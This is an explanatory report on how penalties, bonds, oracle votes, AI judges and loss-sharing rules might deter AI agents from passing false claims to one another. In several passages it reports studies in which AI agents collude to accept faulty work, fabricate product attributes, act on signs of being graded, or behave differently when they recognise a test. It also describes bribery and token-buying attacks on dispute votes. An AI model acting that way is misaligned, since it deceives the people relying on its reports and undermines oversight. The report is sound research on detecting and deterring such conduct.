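The study did not penalise false claims, and it used model versions that were never released. It therefore shows how training on scores can go wrong, but it does not measure how often training against falsehood fails. The problem may also be hard for developers to detect. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its Claude Opus 4.8 model. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the analysis found internal signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

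### What the operator can change

No experiment described here put a real company's money at risk, so none tests the whole operator route. For that route to work, a penalty has to make the operator act, and the operator's action has to be effective. Several of the results are relevant to the second condition.

The most effective change in Cahyono's study removed the cause of the misconduct and needed no penalty. Once the agents learned they could send complete logs, those that had been colluding read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. If the research agent writes "valid" because it has no access to the register, the data company would do better to give it access than to tell it about the bond.

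Replacing the agent was less reliable. When Cahyono swapped one of two colluding agents for a fresh copy and kept the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. Replacing both agents worked better for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, but collusion still returned in every DeepSeek run. If the data company rewards closed files, a new research agent may soon behave as the old one did.

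SPARC also looks like a success for the operator route. A merchant's owner could install software that tells the agent to undo its last change whenever the ratings fall. The owner would bear the penalty and the model would follow instructions, so it would not matter whether the model cared about sales.

The first step depends on the operator's costs. In the earlier calculation, an $80 bond can be too small to justify even a $1 register search. An operator may also find a cheaper response than improving accuracy, such as telling its agent to write vaguely. The data company probably rents its model from a developer, in which case a penalty affects the model's training only if the developer loses business or bears some of the cost.

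### Why the results differ

Some penalties indicated what the model had done wrong, or at least what to undo, and others did not. A falling rating could reflect a false claim, a high price or a better rival. A human merchant would try to find out which, but Yang and colleagues' AI merchants mostly carried on as before. Cahyono's unexplained penalty had little effect, perhaps for the same reason, since adding a message that identified the violation made a large difference to one of the three models.

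Models also seem to respond better to incentives described to them than to those they have to infer from experience. Shi and colleagues described all the payoffs before a single choice, and the models often took the more profitable option. Teo's largest model contributed more when told that others would contribute more, about as strongly as people do, but unlike people it did not adjust over ten rounds. The merchants that read CARP's rule and kept fabricating are an exception. Their prompt also told them that they would lose buyers if they omitted any attractive attribute a rival listed, and the rule included no figures to weigh against that.

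The size of the penalty also varied. Liu and colleagues' effective deposits were worth ten or twenty completed tasks, while Cahyono's penalty only cancelled the reward for one judgement. In the cheap-talk benchmark, there were no profitable lies for a penalty to deter.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues used training to change what models believed, partly to avoid this. When they instead described a conflict between the grader and users in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the users. A model that reads about an invented currency or a deposit might likewise do what it thinks the researchers want to see, which could make a penalty look more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

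### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies combines checkable factual claims made by one agent to another, a reason to lie, and a penalty that varies while everything else stays fixed. The certificate example could become such an experiment. Research agents would report on suppliers whose certificates the experimenters had created, so the experimenters would know which reports were true. Each agent would earn a $20 commission for every supplier it cleared and could pay $1 to search a register.

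Some agents would then face a penalty and others would not, and half of each group would receive a note telling them to undo their last change. Varying the penalty and the note separately would fill the gap in Yang and colleagues' design. If the note worked equally well without a penalty, the penalty would be unnecessary for this purpose.

They could also test whether models respond to penalties as the bond formulas assume. With a 25% chance of detection, a $40 bond should not deter a lie that earns $20, but a $160 bond should. A $1,000 bond with a 4% chance of detection should deter the lie as well as the $160 bond does, because the expected loss is $40 in both cases. If agents lied less under the $1,000 bond, they would be reacting more to the figure in the prompt than to the expected loss.

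The researchers should count vague statements, silences and register searches as well as false claims, because a penalised agent might become vague or say nothing instead of making false claims. They should also remove all mention of the penalty halfway through to see whether any improvement lasts.

The other two routes need separate tests. To test training, a developer could penalise one copy of a model according to the register and another according to a judge that the researchers know how to fool, then compare the two copies on claims that the judge gets wrong. To test the operator route, companies would run agents with their own money at stake, and the researchers would impose penalties on a random half of the companies. They would mainly measure what the companies changed and whether those changes made their agents' claims more accurate.

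## Who decides that a claim was false, and who pays along a chain?

Before anyone can sue the data company, take its bond or lower its agent's rating, somebody has to decide that the entry about supplier S was false. The register makes that easy for a claim about a certificate, but much of what agents tell each other is harder to judge.

| How people can judge a claim | Example | When the answer comes | Main difficulty |
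|---|---|---|---|
| By computation or lookup | "The register shows a valid certificate for S on 1 June" | At once | The register may be wrong |
| By a later event | "S will deliver by 30 June" | After the buyer has had to decide | One late delivery is weak evidence against a forecast of 90% |
| By expert judgement | "S's welds are strong enough for this part" | After an inspection | Experts are expensive and can disagree |
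| Not at all | "S's warehouse was empty on 3 March", when only one agent looked | Never | The only evidence is the agent's own report |

Careful wording can make a claim easier to judge. Nobody can look up whether bitcoin's unknown creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, has moved any coins, so a contract on the betting site Polymarket depends on activity in wallets that the firm Arkham attributes to Nakamoto. Even so, users had challenged two proposed "Yes" answers by early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

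### Acting before the verdict

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. It settles its questions through UMA, a blockchain service where an answer backed by a bond stands unless somebody challenges it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that the challenge window lasts from two hours to two days, and that resolving a dispute takes another two to four days.

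An AI agent can act on a claim well before a dispute over it is settled. Suppose the research agent posts its entry at 9:00 on Monday with a two-day window for objections, and the purchasing agent places its order a minute later. The auditing agent objects on Wednesday morning and the verdict arrives on Sunday, by which time the parts may already be on a lorry.

The purchasing agent could wait for the window to close, but that helps only if somebody objects in time. If 2% of certificates have lapsed and somebody challenges a quarter of false entries, waiting saves an average of 2% × 25% × $50,000 = $250. If a two-day delay would cost the factory more than that, the agent should order without waiting, preferably after a $1 search of the register.

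It could also place an order that it can still cancel. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, suggest something similar for audits of AI reasoning. An application would act on a fast preliminary result and undo its action if the final result differed. They would still require medical and financial applications to wait for the final result. A shared memory could help readers choose by showing how long each entry remains open to challenge.

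### Paying voters to side with the majority

When a dispute at UMA goes to a vote, the holders of its digital token decide. Their votes count in proportion to their tokens and stay secret until voting ends. Voters in the minority pay a fine.

The fine is meant to encourage honesty, because a voter who expects the others to vote for the truth is safest doing the same. But voters have the same reason to vote for a falsehood if everyone expects it to win. Suppose a voter gains $10 in the majority and loses $10 in the minority. The voter knows that S's certificate has lapsed, but sees a 60% chance that large holders will push through "valid". Voting "lapsed" then loses $2 on average, while voting "valid" gains $2.

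A briber can exploit this cheaply. Suppose majority voters earn $10 and minority voters get nothing. The briber promises $11 to anyone who votes "valid" and loses. A "valid" vote now earns $10 if "valid" wins and $11 if it loses. A "lapsed" vote earns nothing if "valid" wins and $10 if it loses. Every voter earns more by voting "valid" in either case, so "valid" wins and the briber pays nobody. Crowdfund Insider's *Polymarket and UMA are Building Prediction Markets Oracle with EigenLayer* describes this type of attack as a potential weakness of such systems and says UMA has been working on a defence.

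A large token holder doesn't need to bribe anyone. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that once the truth is clear, contracts on the losing side cost almost nothing. An attacker could buy a million of them at 2 cents each, for $20,000, then use its tokens to win the vote and collect $1 million. If the vote is final, the voters who told the truth pay the fine instead of the attacker. The attacker's tokens might lose value if people stopped trusting UMA, but that loss has no fixed relation to the profit from one contract.

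### The minerals deal and later disputes

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that somebody proposed "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, somebody else challenged the proposal, and UMA's process still ended in "Yes". Malwa (2025) reported that Polymarket conceded the contract had settled too soon but refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure.

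ForkLog relayed a report that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of the votes. That is not a majority, so other voters must have chosen "Yes" too. They may have believed "Yes" was correct, held "Yes" contracts themselves, or expected the large holder's side to win.

A 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis, which appears in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Over a year, at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. The foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket pointed out that only 0.2% of its contracts ever reach a vote.

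One voter who bet on the disputes he judged told the newspaper that people without money at stake spend at most five minutes researching. That may be true, but his bets also gave him a reason to favour one answer. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

Other disputes were about the meaning of a word. In 2025, traders argued over whether a dark jacket and trousers worn by Ukraine's president counted as a suit. Dina (2026) reported that a $345 million contract stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement with Iran might not count as "permanent" peace. An adjudicator would face the same difficulty in judging the claim "supplier S is reliable".

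A lopsided vote doesn't settle such arguments. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that traders protested another result that same month, even though 98.6% of UMA's voting power had supported "No" on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May. A near-unanimous vote can mean that the answer was obvious, but when the minority is fined, it can also mean that voters chose the side they expected to win.

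### Adding an appeal

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but allowing an appeal. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong could post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to check it. The reviewer could take the stakes of those who had backed a false answer and use them to compensate the victims. The system would also estimate how much someone could gain from a false verdict, and hold the vote only if controlling it required at least that much stake.

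A simulation based on past disputes estimated the voters' pay. For 99% of the disputes the system accepted, it had to pay voters no more than about $120 in total per dispute under the baseline assumptions, and less than $500 if checking was expensive. That is little for a $7 million contract but more than the $80 bond behind the certificate claim. Small claims need a cheaper test, such as a lookup or a single adjudicator whom both sides trust. Simple rules can also prevent some disputes, since more than half of the challenges in the study concerned answers that people had proposed too early.

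### AI agents as judges

In 2025 UMA launched the Optimistic Truth Bot, an AI agent that publishes its answers alongside those of human proposers but stakes no money. UMA (2025) put its accuracy at over 90%. The bot sorts questions much as the table above does. For prices and sports scores it runs a short program that queries a data source, and for open questions it searches the web. UMA (2025) explained in a later post that a further stage rejects an answer if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite. A similar check in a shared memory could be circular, because agents that already believed the false entry would count as evidence for it.

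Language models often reach the same verdicts as UMA's voters. Wen, Zhou and Huang (*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026) gave five models 259 settled disputes and told them to use only information from before the decision. The best model agreed with UMA 89.58% of the time. Agreement with UMA doesn't show that a verdict is true, since a model that matched UMA perfectly would also have answered "Yes" on the minerals deal.

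Kota used a better standard, the verified outcomes of 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, whose staff check results against official sources. Three models from different companies received the same search results for each question.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Single models | 81.2% to 82.4% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after reading each other's reasoning | 76.1% |

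Discussion hurt because confident models with wrong answers persuaded others to abandon right ones. Voting helped little because the models tended to miss the same questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so by the formula for correlated sources, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

In Kota's most useful result, all three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions and were right on 97.87% of those. People could judge the rest. Accuracy varied by subject, from 93% on sports to 58% on companies, which is discouraging for anyone who wants models to settle claims about suppliers. Newer models may do better.

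### Paying for reports that predict other reports

An adjudicator has no way to check some claims. In "Eliciting Informative Feedback" (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying reviewers according to how well their reports predict those of other reviewers, a method called peer prediction.

Suppose half of all suppliers are reliable. A reviewer who looks into a reliable supplier gets a good impression 80% of the time, and one who looks into an unreliable supplier gets a good impression 20% of the time. A reviewer with a good impression of S should therefore think it 80% likely that S is reliable. The chance that a second reviewer also gets a good impression is

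0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

After a bad impression, the chance is 32%. The system converts the first reviewer's report into one of these two predictions and charges the quadratic penalty used for stated probabilities, up to $100.

| First reviewer reports | Penalty if the second reports "good" | Penalty if the second reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" (a 68% prediction) | $10.24 | $46.24 |
| "Bad" (a 32% prediction) | $46.24 | $10.24 |

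If the second reviewer is honest, a first reviewer with a good impression of S expects to lose $21.76 by reporting it and $34.72 by lying. A reviewer who guesses without looking expects to lose $28.24, so looking is worthwhile if it costs less than $6.48. A fixed fee could cover the penalties, and nobody has to find out whether S is reliable.

The method has a well-known weakness. If every reviewer says "good" without looking, each loses only $10.24, which is better than honesty.

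Drazen Prelec's "A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data" (2004) describes a different system, in which respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The system pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of reviewers call S unreliable, but the average prediction was 25%. With averages taken as Prelec specifies, "unreliable" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and "reliable" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, so a minority can earn more than the majority. The idea is that people who have had a bad experience with S think such experiences are more common than other people do, so they predict a higher share of "unreliable" answers. Prelec's proof requires many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have seen.

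### When the judges share a model

Agents built on one model don't fit these assumptions well, because they may agree for reasons unrelated to the supplier. Suppose copies of one model read S's brochure and 90% of them report "good", whatever S is like. The auditing agent has read delivery records showing that S is unreliable. Under the same penalties, its expected loss is $42.64 if it reports "bad" and $13.84 if it reports "good", so the accurate report costs it an extra $28.80. Johnson considered peer prediction for shared knowledge bases but chose reputation instead, partly because agents with similar training may not meet the assumptions of peer prediction.

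*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents share errors. Ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B traded on questions with one true and one false answer. Each started with $100 and bought an answer when its confidence in that answer was higher than the price. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market got 67.6% of answers right, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. That gap is within the margin of error, but the market didn't help, and raising the number of agents to 40 made no difference.

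Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers evaluators preferred. Begin and colleagues compared the same model before and after this stage.

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
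| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

After this training, the larger model was a much better judge, but adding more copies of it to a panel helped less. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges before the training and 1.3 after it.

Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.2 independent judges. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more likely. But Kota found correlations above 0.5 between different companies' models on questions about real events, so the choice of test doesn't fully explain the correlation.

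### The TRUST auditing scheme

TRUST tries to get reliable verdicts by having a mixed panel audit the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Software splits the reasoning into steps, records how they depend on each other, and assigns arithmetic to programs, simpler arguments to language models, and the hardest steps to people. The auditors vote in secret, and the system combines the results for all the steps into one verdict.

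Auditors earn money for correct votes and can lose it for wrong ones. In Huang and colleagues' example, a correct vote earns 6 units, and a wrong one costs 8 units with a probability of up to 50%. A human auditor who is wrong 30% of the time then earns at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per vote

An auditor who always votes wrongly loses 4 units per vote at the highest penalty rate. Huang and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, honest auditors almost certainly make a profit, malicious ones almost certainly lose money, and wrong verdicts are rare.

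The proof assumes that auditors make their errors independently. When five AI auditors each err 5% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong in about 0.1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% of cases if they always make the same errors.

The payments can also reward auditors who approve every step without checking it. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct. If the figure is 80%, such an auditor earns 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4 units per vote, more than the honest auditor earns in their example. Huang and colleagues suggest catching these auditors by planting steps with known errors. The people running a shared memory could likewise add false certificate claims to the review queue and remove them before other agents could read them.

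In a test on 200 annotated pieces of reasoning, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, against 68.7% for a majority vote and 67.7% for the best single model. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the votes, TRUST was right 63.4% of the time and the majority vote 61.4%. In a test with 15 doctoral students as human auditors, TRUST also did better than an all-human panel, but that test covered only ten maths problems.

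In a separate test on 200 questions, however, TRUST scored 34.1%, while the model GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.9% on its own. That model also approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than another model's. An operator therefore shouldn't let a model judge a dispute about a claim that the same model wrote.

### Inventions that break no rule

Some schemes judge an agent's conduct rather than the truth of its claims. They check, for example, whether it cited a source, answered objections and voted honestly. Johnson's system relies on rules of this kind. The research agent could invent a register entry, sincerely believe it, cite it in the right format and defend it politely without breaking any of them. Johnson therefore concludes that such rules cannot detect the invention.

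Johnson's companion review, *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), screened 160 papers on online platforms, trust and groups of agents. It concludes that without outside verification, a knowledge base will accumulate false entries however well its members behave. Conduct rules can still help by requiring citations that somebody can look up. In the certificate example, one search would show that the entry was invented.

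### Three ways to divide the loss

Suppose an adjudicator has found the certificate entry false, and somebody has to bear the $50,000 loss. The data company's agent copied "valid" from a brochure, the briefing service's agent repeated it, and the manufacturer's agent placed the order without searching the register.

| Rule | Data company | Briefing service | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The originator pays | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
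| The last agent able to check pays | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Shares follow contribution | $22,222 | $5,556 | $22,222 |

Making the originator pay gives it a reason to be careful, and one search by the originator can protect every reader. But if 200 buyers each lost $50,000, the data company would owe $10 million, so it might stop sharing information. The briefing service would have no reason to check anything, and neither would the manufacturer if it could count on full repayment. The rule also needs to define the originator, because when a series of summaries gradually drops a warning, the first false statement may come from an agent that changed only a word or two.

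Under the second rule, the manufacturer bears its own loss because its agent could have searched the register. This rule is easy to apply, since no money has to change hands, and it gives every buyer a reason to spend $1 on a search. But the data company could go on posting false entries, and 200 buyers would repeat the same search. An operator might also avoid giving its agent access to a register so that nobody could say the agent was able to check. A court could prevent this by asking what the operator could reasonably have arranged. Only the inspection agent could have checked the claim about the empty warehouse, so in that case this rule would make the originator pay.

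The third rule requires measuring how much each failure contributed to the harm. One method, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, adds the failures one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the chance of harm. Suppose investigators rerun the purchasing agent many times and find that it places the bad order in 90% of runs when it sees both the entry and the briefing, and in 60% when it sees only the entry. It never places that order if the entry is correct or if it searches the register.

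The briefing matters only when the other two failures are already present, and it then adds 30 percentage points. It comes last in a third of the possible orders, so its average contribution is 10 points. The false entry and the missing search each contribute 40 points on average. Dividing the $50,000 in proportion to these averages gives the amounts in the table.

This gives all three companies a reason to take care, but a weaker one than if each bore the whole loss. The $300 inspection, for example, would prevent an expected loss of $1,000. If four companies shared that loss equally, each would save only $250 by paying for the inspection, so none would pay for it alone. The method can also take a lot of work, because three failures can occur in eight combinations and 20 in more than a million, although investigators could test a sample.

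### Finding the agent at fault

The originator rule and the contribution rule both depend on finding out what each agent did wrong. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested how well automated methods do this, using Who&When, a benchmark of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent and step that caused each failure. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, later identified the agent at fault 77% of the time, but in an easier test that used agents the researchers had disabled.

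Blaming the wrong company is unfair and also weakens deterrence. Suppose a method identifies the company at fault out of three 53.5% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two. The company at fault then has a 53.5% chance of paying, and each innocent company has a 23% chance. Being careless raises a company's chance of paying by only about 30 percentage points, so the penalty would have to be about 3.3 times as large as under a perfect method to deter carelessness equally well. At 77% accuracy, it would have to be about 1.5 times as large.

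False claims can be easier to trace than other failures. If every entry in the shared memory names its writer and its source, an investigator can trace the order back to the first text containing the word "valid" and compare that text with the register. If the claim passed through a series of summaries, the record also shows who changed which words, but somebody still has to judge which change was careless.

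Companies could avoid some of these investigations by agreeing in advance how to split losses. The data company might agree to bear 60% of any loss from a false certificate entry and the manufacturer 40%. An adjudicator would then only have to decide whether the entry was false and how large the loss was. However, a careless data company would pay the same share as a careful one that had been misled by the register, so the contract might need to lower the data company's share if it could produce a saved copy of the register page.
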